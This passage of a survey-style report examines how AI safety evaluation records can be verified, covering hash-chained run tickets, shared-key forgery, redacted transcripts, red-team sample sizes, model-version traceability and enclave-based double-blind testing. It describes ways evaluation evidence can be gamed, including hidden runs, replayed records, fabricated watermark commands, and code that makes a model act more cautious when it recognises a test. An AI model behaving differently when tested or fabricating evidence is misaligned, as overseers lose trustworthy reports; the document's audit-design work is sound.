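| Same protocol in both groups | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Complete accounting | Pass | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Permission to report the results | Granted | Blocked | Blocked |

The records formed a hash chain, and the researchers withheld the last record. The other 29 still formed a valid chain, so an auditor checking only the chain would not have noticed the omission. The verifier detected it because the manifest listed 30 runs.

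Without the private openings, the verifier could still account for every run, but all six economic claims and both guardrail claims became inconclusive. The public receipt showed the seller's profit, but the verifier did not accept the figure because it couldn't recompute it. The researchers had recorded their prediction and its hash beforehand, and the result matched the prediction exactly. This match is less impressive than it sounds because the verifier follows fixed rules that the researchers wrote.

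The order of events is also less certain than the precise times suggest. The manifest's recorded time is 08:13:17.826. The researchers' log shows that the OpenTimestamps servers acknowledged it at 08:13:20.192, and the first ticket followed five milliseconds later. A Bitcoin block later confirmed that the manifest existed, but such a confirmation typically takes about an hour, and all 30 runs, at about two seconds each, could have finished in about a minute. The block alone therefore can't show that the manifest came before the runs. An evaluator could fix this by waiting for the confirmation before starting the first run.

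One operator also held all three local keys, which sign the manifest, sign the tickets and open the private evidence. That operator could have rehearsed the experiment many times before signing anything. *ClaimReceipt* states this limit and attaches a warning to every pass that the result applies only to runs with a ticket. To reduce the problem, someone outside the evaluator would have to issue the tickets and see every request that reaches the model.

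The format adds very little computing time. Creating the ticket and receipt took 428 microseconds per sale, or 0.021% of the time the model spent generating text, and an auditor could verify a sale in 734 microseconds. Each sale used 9.9 kilobytes of storage, of which 2.64 were public. At that size, the invented evaluator's 1,024 runs would need about 10 megabytes, although long agent transcripts would need much more.

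### Could an outsider follow the specification?

An auditor can write a separate verifier only if the specification is clear. The researchers tested its clarity by asking a language model to predict the verdicts on the 11 planted faults from the specification. The model reached its output limit before giving a final answer, so the planned test produced no valid result.

They then asked about each fault separately, which the plan didn't allow for. Ten of the 11 answers were readable, and three matched the verifier. Most of the errors concerned timing. The meaning of a missing file depends on whether it disappeared before or after the evaluator committed to it, and the specification didn't include this information.

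The researchers suggest adding the timing to each fault's description, but they left the specification unchanged because testing a revised version on the same 11 faults would give it an unfair advantage. One model's answers aren't enough to tell whether the specification was unclear or the model misread it. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the perfect scores elsewhere in the paper, which all come from people who already knew what the specification meant.

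The evidence also comes from a single simulation and one main family of models. A safety evaluation would need its own list of claims and dependencies. To recompute a refusal rate, for example, an auditor would need the full answers, the definition of a refusal, and the judge's version and instructions.

### Scoring the evidence in a log

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, July 2026) applies a more general test to existing logs. Its software checks for 12 kinds of evidence, including the model's exact version, the scorer's identity, the agent's permissions and a record of errors. Each kind earns 1 point if present, 0.5 if partly present and 0 if missing, and the overall score is the average.

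| Log | Score |
|---|---|
| Coding session from a public dataset | 0.458 |
| Web research session from a public dataset | 0.458 |
| Log from AISI's Inspect software, with a stand-in model | 0.667 |
| Invented log, written to include most of the evidence | 0.833 |

None of the four logs earned the software's top verdict, and none came from a published safety evaluation. The highest score went to an example that Solozobov made up. The donors of the public sessions never meant them as evidence for a safety claim, so the sessions' low scores don't show that the donors did anything wrong.

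The scores are also somewhat inflated. Two of the 12 fields describe the purpose and limits of the check, and the software can award points for them without finding anything in the log. Leaving out these fields reduces the coding session's score to 0.35.

An average score can hide a gap that makes a claim impossible to check. A log that lacks only the identity of its scorer would get 0.917, but an auditor couldn't repeat the scoring. The coding and web research sessions have the same score, although the first doesn't identify a scorer and the second has gaps in its messages and tool calls. Solozobov proposes using the score of the weakest property that a claim depends on, but the released software still reports the average.

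In the closest comparison, Solozobov wrote two versions of the same customer-service exchange about billing, both with the result "success". The basic version scored 0.542. Adding an exact model digest, a description of the scorer, a named monitor and its scores raised the score to 0.667. A release check that required the scorer's identity blocked the basic version and accepted the other.

A companion check tests coverage within a single run. In one invented example, a safety monitor should have scored three risky actions but scored only one, missing a money transfer and the deletion of a record. The monitor's name appeared in the log, so a check for the name alone would have passed. The companion check blocked the release, although it can't tell whether the monitor's one score was right. The main score has a similar limit. Solozobov's software checks only whether the evidence is present,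 so a claim can have all its evidence and still be false.

### What the holder of a shared key can forge

An evaluator and an auditor could protect their records with a shared secret key. The evaluator computes a tag from the record and the key, and the auditor uses the same key to check the tag. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) tests this method in software that checks saved machine learning models before loading them. The software stores each model with a small file containing the model's SHA-256 digest and, optionally, an HMAC tag. Dhekne calls this file a manifest, but it describes one model and doesn't list planned runs. In the eight tests below, simple Python objects stood in for the models.

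| What someone does | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes the model and leaves its description alone | Rejected |
| Changes the digest in an untagged description | Rejected |
| Replaces the model and its untagged description together | Accepted |
| Changes the model's stated type in an untagged description | Accepted |
| Replaces a tagged pair with an untagged one | Rejected |
| Tags a replacement with an unknown key | Rejected |
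| Tags a replacement with the shared key | Accepted |
| Presents an old tagged pair again | Accepted |

Dhekne expected all eight results, including the four in which the software accepted a forgery. The results show how the system behaves in these cases, but they do not measure how often it would catch a real attacker.

If the evaluator and the auditor share a key, either could have made a valid tag, so the auditor can't use the tag to prove to a reader that the evaluator wrote the evaluation record. A signature avoids this problem because only the evaluator holds the private key.

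A signature alone would not prevent the last forgery in the table, in which an evaluator presents a valid summary from an earlier test as though it described the current model. The signed lines of the repaired summary therefore include the model's build number and the week of the test.

Dhekne also timed verification. A one-gibibyte file (about 1.07 billion bytes) took 3.3 seconds on the test machine, so hashing should rarely be the slow part of an audit.

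### Publishing a rewritten transcript

Readers would learn more from a transcript with the sensitive parts removed than from its digest alone. *REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) tested a method of producing such transcripts, called RedAct. The method was designed for companies that give agents private files of formulas, thresholds and working methods, known as skills, which a competitor may be able to reconstruct from a published transcript. A language model lists the items to protect, a person removes duplicates from the list, and a language model rewrites the transcript to make those items vague.

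Xu and colleagues tried this on 75 long tasks, using six commercial models. Agents without skills passed 68.0% of the intermediate checks on average, and agents with the original skills passed 76.5%. Agents passed 73.5% with skills reconstructed from the unedited transcripts and 67.5% with skills reconstructed from the rewritten ones, which is slightly less than with no skills.

Rewriting was less effective on the hard tasks than on average. Skills from the unedited transcripts raised the pass rate on those tasks from 51.3% to 57.8%, and skills from the rewritten transcripts raised it to 56.1%, so rewriting removed only about a quarter of the benefit. It worked better against two other ways of reusing the transcripts, both of which had pass rates below the 51.3% baseline.

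The rewritten transcripts kept between 91.0% and 96.6% of the final answers, tool names and other details that Xu and colleagues counted as evidence for an audit. Two people rated 50 of the transcripts for usefulness in an audit and gave them an average of 6.48 out of 10. On this scale, a 5 or 6 means a reader can tell roughly what the agent did but can't locate specific errors, and a 7 or 8 means the main steps are clear but some details are missing.

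RedAct removed 70.6% of the protected items. A company might accept that rate for a trade secret, but it would be dangerous for a transcript that explains how to make a weapon. An evaluator would have to check every rewritten transcript by hand or publish only those from harmless tasks.

Two other features make RedAct unsuitable for safety evaluations in its present form. The rewriting model is instructed not to mark what it removes, so readers can't see where the gaps are. RedAct also adds watermarks to some transcripts so that the company can later recognise a model trained on them. The watermarks include a command the agent never ran, with an invented result, and sentences saying that the agent verified something, all of which would be fabricated evidence in a safety evaluation.

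An evaluator could adapt the idea by leaving out the watermarks and marking every cut. If it also published a commitment to the original transcript, an auditor could compare the original with the edited version and tell readers whether the edits were fair.

### Weak claims from intact records

A complete and accurate record can still support only a weak safety claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much an evaluation shows when the model gives no harmful answers. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.) If the model gives a harmful answer to a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$.

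| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first column is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A clean result on all of them is good evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100, but a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would also get one more often than not. With 95% confidence, the clean result shows only that the rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

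If the invented evaluator had found no compliant answers in its 1,024 runs, the limit would be 0.29%. A service receiving a million similar requests a day could still give about 2,900 harmful answers daily without contradicting that result. Opening every transcript would confirm the count of zero, but it wouldn't lower the limit.

Developers often want to claim that a new model is safer than an old one. Suppose the new model's harm rate is either the old rate $p$ or half of it. A clean result multiplies the odds that the rate is still $p$ by

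$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

With 1,024 prompts, this divides the odds by about 174 if the old rate is 1%, but by only 1.7 if it is 0.1%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks can support claims about common harms but are far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The underlying mathematics dates from 1983. The real harm rates of today's models are mostly unknown, so Kaur's figures show what a test could establish at an assumed rate.

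The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, but benchmark writers often make many prompts from one template. If the invented evaluator's requests came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same group, the 1,024 requests would carry about as much information as 539 independent ones. A summary should therefore include both the number of requests and how the evaluator wrote them.

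Even the word "case" can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that in four cases out of 328 prompts, Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts had a problem, not how many responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, and Kaur points out that readers can't calculate the rate of harmful responses from the published figures. An auditor could calculate it from the transcripts, but only if the evaluator had kept all five responses to every prompt.

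The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user messages and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. A clean result on one kind of prompt does not limit the harm rate for another unless there is reason to think the model responds to both similarly. However, most of the real messages were ordinary conversation, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send.

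Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence with fewer attempts, but only if their method distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. If a team's attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the attack instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns divide the odds by only about 7.6. Each campaign counts as one trial even if it includes a hundred messages, because the attackers adapt each message to the last answer.

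To interpret a failed attack, readers need to know how often the same method succeeds against a model known to be unsafe and against an acceptable one. Kaur says developers routinely build suitable unsafe models for comparison but almost never publish the success rate. A summary could include both rates without revealing the attack.

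## How published reports use hashes of withheld records

Several AI research reports from 2026 include hashes of files, some of which the authors kept private. None of the five reports in the table below tests whether a model is dangerous. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) comes closest to a safety evaluation, because it tests whether a system for training language models reveals private data. *A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (Schelpe, 2026) and *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) report on products from their authors' own companies. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) studies how small models recover from coding mistakes. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) studies how a prompt's layout affects the program a model writes.

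In all five, the authors computed the digests themselves.

| Report | What the authors hashed | When | Who can see the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schelpe | 41 result files | After the tests, on publication | People who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Politis and Pappas | A transcript of three training runs, and 7.4 gigabytes of captured data | After the runs | Only the authors |
| Rykhtik | Task lists, the analysis plan and model weights, among other files | Before the test, by his own records | Anyone, for the answers and grades; the collection program and pilot logs stay private |
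| Yadav | The evidence the model received for each question, among other files | In a signed release, after the tests | Anyone, except for the program that chose the evidence |
| Panossian | The study plan and the output data | The plan before the test, with outside timestamps; the data later | Anyone, for the plan and both datasets |

### Result files behind a contract

Schelpe's product leaves a small open model unchanged and gives it a growing store of solved problems to reuse. In the main test, four such models each answered 180 out of 180 new examples of nine stored problem types without generating any text. The report deliberately omits the method, the design and the settings. Instead, it offers a public test page and a manifest with the SHA-256 digests of 41 result files. (This manifest lists files that already exist, not planned runs.)

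An auditor who signs the non-disclosure agreement can check that the files haven't changed since publication. But without the method, the auditor may not be able to tell how the system reached its answers or whether the test was fair. Schelpe also published the digests after he had the results, so they don't rule out earlier runs that went worse. The agreement could also stop the auditor from telling readers what the files show. An evaluator using this arrangement should agree beforehand that the auditor may publish a verdict.

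One of the hashed files contains a review of competing products. Schelpe says he found none that combines his system's three main features, but readers can't see the full list of products to check whether he missed one. He also didn't test the comparison in the report's title himself. He ran no frontier models and relied on figures their developers had published.

The test page may be more useful to readers than the digests, because anyone can send the system a problem and time the answer. But visitors have to rely on the company's software for the most important figure, the number of tokens used, which the page displays. They are also testing the current system, which may differ from the one that produced the published results.

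### A transcript that stays on its host

Politis and Pappas studied a system in which someone with private text rents a cloud computer to help train a language model. The text owner's computer converts the text into rows of numbers and sends them to the cloud in batches of 80. In each batch, 32 rows come from the training text and 48 are decoys, and the system is meant to hide which are which from the cloud.

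The cloud processes the batch and returns its output. The owner's computer works out how wrong the output was and sends back a gradient, a set of numbers the cloud uses to adjust its part of the model. The error calculation leaves out the decoys, so their gradients are exactly zero, and the cloud can identify the real rows by their nonzero gradients. This worked on all 4,096 batches in each of nine runs. The method didn't reveal the text, and an attack that guessed the words did only slightly better than always guessing the most common one.

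An earlier evaluation had passed the same system after examining the rows that the owner sends to the cloud but not the gradients that follow. Hashing every record from that evaluation would not have exposed the problem, because the records could all have been genuine and unchanged. A manifest of planned runs would not have exposed it either, because no run was missing. The evaluators needed a list of everything the cloud could observe. Politis and Pappas now publish such a list, which shows that they have tested only three of its nine entries. A safety evaluator could include a similar list in a public summary, for example to show that a test covered a model's answers but not the commands the model ran.

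Politis and Pappas kept a complete transcript of three of their training runs, covering 30,000 training steps and 180,636 events. They published its hashes, a manifest and the program that verifies the transcript. The transcript stays on the machine where it is stored, under what they call their raw-data policy. They report that the program found all four expected kinds of message for every step, but nobody else can repeat that check. The hashes will be useful only if they later give an auditor access to the transcript.

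Their paper has a table showing which results an outsider can recompute from the released files, and it lists the complete transcript as "no; host-only by policy". They also wrote a second scoring program, which matched their nine main results to within a millionth of a percentage point. They released a report of this comparison but not the program or the data it used, so they say nobody can rerun the check from the release.

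The released files let readers find one mistake. Politis and Pappas fixed a protocol file in advance, which says they would test the model on whole documents it hadn't seen in training. Their program instead cut one continuous text into blocks and set some of them aside. They left the file unchanged and reported the mismatch. If they had published only the file's hash, readers would have had to trust their account of the plan.

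### When most of the record is public

Rykhtik withheld much less. He gave two small models 72 programming tasks and, when an answer failed a quick check, compared having the model start over with having it repair the answer. Starting over raised the success rate from 51.4% to 59.7% for one model and from 55.6% to 62.5% for the other, though neither gain was statistically significant after he corrected for multiple comparisons. He released all 226 requests and answers with their grades. When he graded the answers again on a fresh installation, every grade matched.

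A reader can repeat that check without trusting any digest. The check confirms that the grading program gives the same results each time, but not that its tests are good enough. In the study, 36 of the 131 programs that passed the quick checks failed the more thorough final tests.

Rykhtik withheld the private logs from his pilot tests and the program that collected the answers. According to the paper, the program recorded each request before sending it, and halted if it couldn't tell whether an interrupted request had gone through. These records work somewhat like the tickets in *ClaimReceipt*, although Rykhtik doesn't describe signing them. They would help an auditor look for extra attempts. But readers can't inspect the program, and inspecting it wouldn't reveal whether he had also used another one.

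He says that hashes "do not replace omitted files or establish independent review". He also warns that his timestamps don't amount to public preregistration, which means filing a study's plan with an outsider before collecting the data. He published the files afterwards, so nobody else can confirm when he wrote the plan.

Rykhtik's digests of the model weights are easier to use, because anyone who gets the same weights from another source can hash them and compare the results. A match identifies the model but not the settings under which it ran. Rykhtik knows which sampling settings he requested, but says he can't confirm that the software applied all of them.

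### The same answers with two scores

Yadav's product, MemStrata, searches a long chat history for passages that might answer a question and gives up to 24,000 tokens of them to a language model, which writes the answer. For each question in his two main benchmarks, the release includes the exact request to the model, the saved answer and a hash of the evidence. Yadav signed the manifests. The program that selects the evidence is private, so outsiders can check what the model received but can't reproduce the search.

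Yadav tested the public part by sending all 500 requests from one benchmark to the same model again. The model gave the same answer to 467 of them, and the number of correct answers rose from 463 to 464. He describes this as his own replay, not an independent replication. He also reused the old grades for the 467 identical answers, so the test doesn't show how consistent the grader was.

His paper includes a threat model, which describes the attacks that a security measure should and shouldn't stop. The hashes and signatures reveal changes to the release. They can't stop a dishonest person from inventing a test run, using answers they already know, or running the test privately and reporting only favourable results. An evaluator's signature on a safety report has the same limits.

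Yadav got the scores in the paper's title, 95% and 90.91%, by having a language model grade each answer with access to the full chat history. When the grader had only the benchmark's reference answer, the same answers scored 92.6% and 78.25%. On the second benchmark, which has 1,540 questions, grading with the chat history changed 211 grades from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong.

Yadav has a reasonable argument for the higher figures, since a reference answer may be incomplete or mistaken. But he wrote the new grading rules after seeing problems with the old grades, and no human panel has checked which method is more accurate. The signed manifests cover the original, lower scores, while the figures in the title come from a later analysis that he recorded separately. A reader who sees "signed" beside "95%" could easily assume the signature covers that number.

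People also disagree about identical records. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examines company policies on reporting a user's private conversation to the police without being asked. It draws on 27 public documents from six American AI companies. Three of the researchers each made 48 judgments from the same texts. In the final round, all three agreed on 41 and split two to one on the other seven.

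Cheon and colleagues conclude that only OpenAI limits such reports to threats to life or physical safety. They base this on a notice specifically about referrals to the police, but OpenAI's later privacy policy also allows sharing with governments for other purposes, including protecting property. The finding therefore depends on which document takes precedence. A digest could show that neither text had changed, but not which one OpenAI follows.

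A company can edit its web pages at any time, so Cheon and colleagues include the source texts and the dates they read them. A hash of text saved from a page doesn't show that the text matched the page when it was saved. A copy held by somebody else, such as the Internet Archive, is better evidence of that.

### A plan sealed before a public draw

Of the five reports in the table, Panossian's has the strongest evidence of timing. He wanted to know whether two OpenAI models would write more similar programs from a theory if they received it as labelled instructions instead of ordinary prose. He finished his plan on 4 August 2026 and obtained an RFC 3161 timestamp for it, along with three OpenTimestamps commitments.

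He then waited for a number from NIST's public randomness service. The experiment had 16 pairs of prompt sets, and the number determined which set in each pair would use the instructions and which would use the prose. He sent 320 requests in all. The paper is dated 9 August.

The result was negative. Panossian had said he would accept his theory only if it passed all 108 criteria, and it passed 19. The paper reprints the sealed plan unaltered, including three statements that were no longer true by the end of the study. It also reports that an earlier version of the experiment had failed for technical reasons, and that Panossian corrected several flaws before sealing the new plan.

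One of the 26 checks on whether the experiment had run properly failed because of the timestamps. His software verified the stored timestamp files before each calculation, and this step timed out three times. He had to repeat three calculations, which broke his rule of one attempt each. None of the repeats involved a new request to a model. He then recomputed 1,280 digests of the affected data and found no mismatches.

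The timestamps show that Panossian's plan existed before the draw, and the draw shows that he didn't choose which prompts got which format. Neither shows how many requests he sent. Each pair had only two possible arrangements, so a dishonest researcher could run both in advance, using 640 requests, and publish the 320 that matched the draw. They could also repeat the whole test after the draw and keep the best result. Panossian's negative result makes such selection unlikely, since anyone picking from several runs would probably have chosen a more impressive one.

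For each request he reports, Panossian retrieved OpenAI's copy of what he had sent. These copies help to confirm those requests, but they can't show that he made no others. To show that, OpenAI would have to sign a statement, based on its records, of how many requests the account had made. A safety evaluator who tests a model through a developer's API has the same problem, and could ask the developer for the same statement.

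### From the safety report to the model on sale

Even a complete record of a test may describe a different system from the one people use. Yadav found that when a message contained repeated text, the version of his product on sale could select different evidence than the research version he had tested. He estimated that this affected 96 of the 300 questions from one benchmark. After correcting the product, he hashed the evidence it selected for 113 questions, including the affected ones, and all 113 hashes matched those from the research version.

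In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for a public link of this kind at nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They took each company's latest public safety evaluation, such as a system card (a developer's report on a new model and its tests), and checked whether it names the exact version tested, whether customers can still use that version, and whether it explains the tests well enough for someone else to repeat them.

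They found no complete chain from a published evaluation to the model being served. Seven of the nine companies published numerical safety results, but most of them named only a family of models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives detailed scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which dated version produced the scores.

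Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the evaluations used the final released version, which has a fixed name in the API. But for some tests of dangerous abilities, the card gives the highest score from several internal versions, including some with safeguards removed. This is a cautious way to estimate what the model could do, but those scores don't describe the product customers receive.

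A model's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. For example, "deepseek-chat" referred to successive models across ten documented releases in 19 months. The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. Microsoft's Azure service filters harmful content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API doesn't, so a refusal rate measured on one may not apply to the other. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclosed exactly which version it was using.

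Even with an exact name, readers would have to trust the company, because its own software fills in the version name when a model is used through an API. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to confirm that the weights, hidden instructions and safety filters behind an answer were the ones in the evaluation. The repaired summary of the invented evaluator's test names build 4.2.1, but the evaluator has only the developer's word that the test used that build.

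An outsider could repeat some of the tests to see whether the results still hold. However, Abraham and Bucknall judged that the terms of service at six of the nine companies restrict such testing. Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking, and the other five have broader clauses about competing products that a company could apply to benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for people who test models in good faith and in the public interest.

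One person assigned all the survey's scores, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported them but didn't score the companies independently. The researchers read many of their sources in May 2026, so system cards published since then may do better. The survey covers only what the companies disclose, and a company could have a reliable internal record that it doesn't publish.

Abraham and Bucknall scored the companies on 29 questions, none about whether they published hashes of their evaluation transcripts, so the survey can't show how common that practice is. Such hashes would let an auditor check the transcripts behind a system card, but the auditor would still need separate evidence that customers were getting the same model.

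Replicate, a company that hosts models, offers a partial solution by identifying each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeping old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall say that an evaluator who notes the hash can later verify that the model being served is identical, bit for bit, to the one tested. That claim is too strong if the evaluator can't download the files, because someone who sends a request to a hosted model gets back an answer and a version label, and has to trust that the host ran that version.

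## Evaluations run in secure hardware or recorded by a second party

Secure hardware lets a customer rely partly on evidence from the chip instead of trusting the model's host. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that hides its data from the machine's operator. It can produce an attestation, which is a signed statement of what software it ran. An evaluation run inside an enclave therefore leaves evidence that neither the evaluator nor the developer wrote alone. Other designs achieve a similar result by giving a second party its own signed record of each exchange.

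### How an enclave proves what it is running

*Double Blind Evals* explains the mechanism. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who physically examined the memory would find only encrypted data.

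As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The chip signs an attestation containing these hashes, called measurements, and a public key that the enclave has just generated. Only that enclave can read data encrypted with that key.

A measurement shows that the enclave runs some fixed piece of software, but not which one. To make it meaningful, the software's authors publish the source code and a reproducible build, a way of compiling the code that gives everyone exactly the same file. An evaluator can then check an enclave before trusting it with secret test questions:

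1. The evaluator compiles the public code, or asks someone it trusts to do so, and computes the measurements it expects to see.
2. It sends the enclave a fresh random number and gets back an attestation containing that number, so the operator can't reuse an old attestation.
3. It checks the chip's signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements.
4. If everything matches, it encrypts the questions to the enclave's key and sends them.

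The developer goes through the same steps before sending the model's weights, so neither party has to rely on the other's check. However, Intel and AMD keep the lowest layer of software closed, so nobody outside those companies can rebuild it.

A matching measurement doesn't show that the software is safe. If the software allows remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the enclave has signed its measurements. The enclave measures software as it loads, so someone would have to add a further check to catch changes made during the run. *Double Blind Evals* speculates that if a model under test tampered with its own test environment, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt, but this would require such a check.

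### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an evaluation around this mechanism. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the dataset. The auditor sends both to an enclave in encrypted form, and the developer sends the model. The enclave runs the test and signs an attestation, written

$$A_{M,\,AC,\,AD \,\to\, R},$$

which ties the hashes of the model $M$, the audit code $AC$ and the audit data $AD$ to a single overall score $R$. The attestation goes into a transparency log. Anyone who tried to attach the score to a different model or a different test would produce a visible mismatch.

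The design also covers the model customers use. When a customer starts a session, a new enclave loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation linking the prompt, the answer, the model and its audit score. This would connect the evaluated model to the product, a link the *Silent Updates* survey couldn't find at any of nine companies.

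The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a graphics chip (GPU). Schnabl and colleagues therefore used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and compressed it to 4 bits per parameter. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), summarisation and toxic conversation. They repeated the tests on ordinary servers and on a GPU running the uncompressed model.

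| | Enclave, 4 cores | Server, 4 cores | Server, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave was only 10% slower than the four-core server, but it cost about twice as much because it needed a larger machine. Running without a GPU added far more to the cost. Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference is for the ordinary four-core server, while the enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. If each of the invented evaluator's 1,024 runs used 500 tokens, the test would take about three days and cost $30 in this enclave, compared with 42 minutes and 61 cents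 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with a GPU to reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

The enclave doesn't seem to have affected the scores. With 500 questions, the standard error on MMLU is about 2.2 percentage points, which could explain the differences among the first three columns. The gap between those columns and the GPU result comes from the compression and a different limit on text length. The gap matters because the design lets a developer audit a compressed model, prove in an enclave that it came from the full one, and then sell the full one based on that audit. The toxicity rates were nearly the same, but the seven-point gap in accuracy suggests that a compressed model can be a poor guide to the original.

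The attested score also leaves out information that a transcript would contain. When Schnabl and colleagues excluded answers their software couldn't parse, MMLU accuracy in the enclave rose from 51.4% to 57.4%, so about a tenth of the answers must have been unparseable. Their protocol releases only the score, which means a regulator would see neither the parsing failures nor the transcripts that reveal them.

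### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that two outside organisations had tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in an enclave. The model was small and already more than a year old. AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

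AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The enclave was a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU.

PySyft, software made by the non-profit OpenMined, managed the exchange. Each side uploads its code and private files and reviews the other side's code, and nothing runs until both approve. Developers often don't want to show all their code, so PySyft lets them hide parts of it. An automatic check confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator can approve the code without reading those parts.

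A 2024 trial had tested the same approach without real secrets, whereas in 2026 both sides had something to protect. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AISI used GPT-2, an old public model, and a five-row sample of a public biology dataset in the 2024 trial.

| | Google | The evaluators | The public |
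|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Code that ran the model | Yes | Partly | No |
| Test prompts | No | Each saw those in its own run | No |
| Model's answers | No | AVERI decrypted and graded those from its run | No |
| AVERI's findings | In a confidential report | AVERI wrote them | No |
| Method and known gaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* describes AVERI's confidential report to Google as qualitative, with some small-scale figures. No safety score was made public. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, said it took no compensation for the work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits for using their models, including credits from Google DeepMind.

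*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges that the pilot fell short of the design in three ways. Google couldn't rebuild the model's software entirely from public components in the time available, so neither AVERI nor the automatic check could inspect all the code. Nobody outside Google could reproduce the operating system exactly, because its build process uses Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

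These gaps weaken the claim by Isaac and colleagues that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud operator, but here Google was both the operator and the developer under test. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, but an outsider can rule it out only by trusting Google's attestation service and the uninspected code. That code could in principle also have recognised the test environment and made the model more cautious there.

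The computing overhead was probably small. *Double Blind Evals* puts it below 5%, a figure taken from NVIDIA's earlier measurements of the H100, not from the pilot. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The pilot used one GPU, so it did not test the multi-GPU setups that the largest models need.

### Whether the pilot's transcripts survive

A confidential run may leave no record that anyone can audit. In the general design, the enclave sends the evaluator only overall results and then shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory. In AVERI's run, however, staff decrypted and graded the individual answers, so AVERI had readable transcripts after the test. *Double Blind Evals* gives no digests or retention period for these transcripts, so outsiders can't tell whether they still exist.

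If they do, AVERI is probably the only organisation that can read them. OpenMined says Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses in either run. The Singapore institute presumably controls any transcripts from its own run, though neither Google's announcement nor the technical report makes this clear.

Double-blind testing also makes auditing harder, because the developer has no copy of the exchanges for an auditor to compare with the evaluator's transcripts. AVERI could rewrite a transcript today, and Google would have no copy to check it against.

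The enclave could solve this problem without showing Google anything. As Schnabl and colleagues describe, an attestation can include extra data chosen by the software inside the enclave. Before releasing the answers, the software could commit to each transcript with a fresh nonce, combine the commitments in a hash tree and put the 32-byte root in the attestation. The evaluator would keep the transcripts and nonces, and the developer would keep the attestation. An auditor could later confirm that the evaluator's files came from that run of that model. This would rule out invented transcripts and later edits, provided the enclave was secure.

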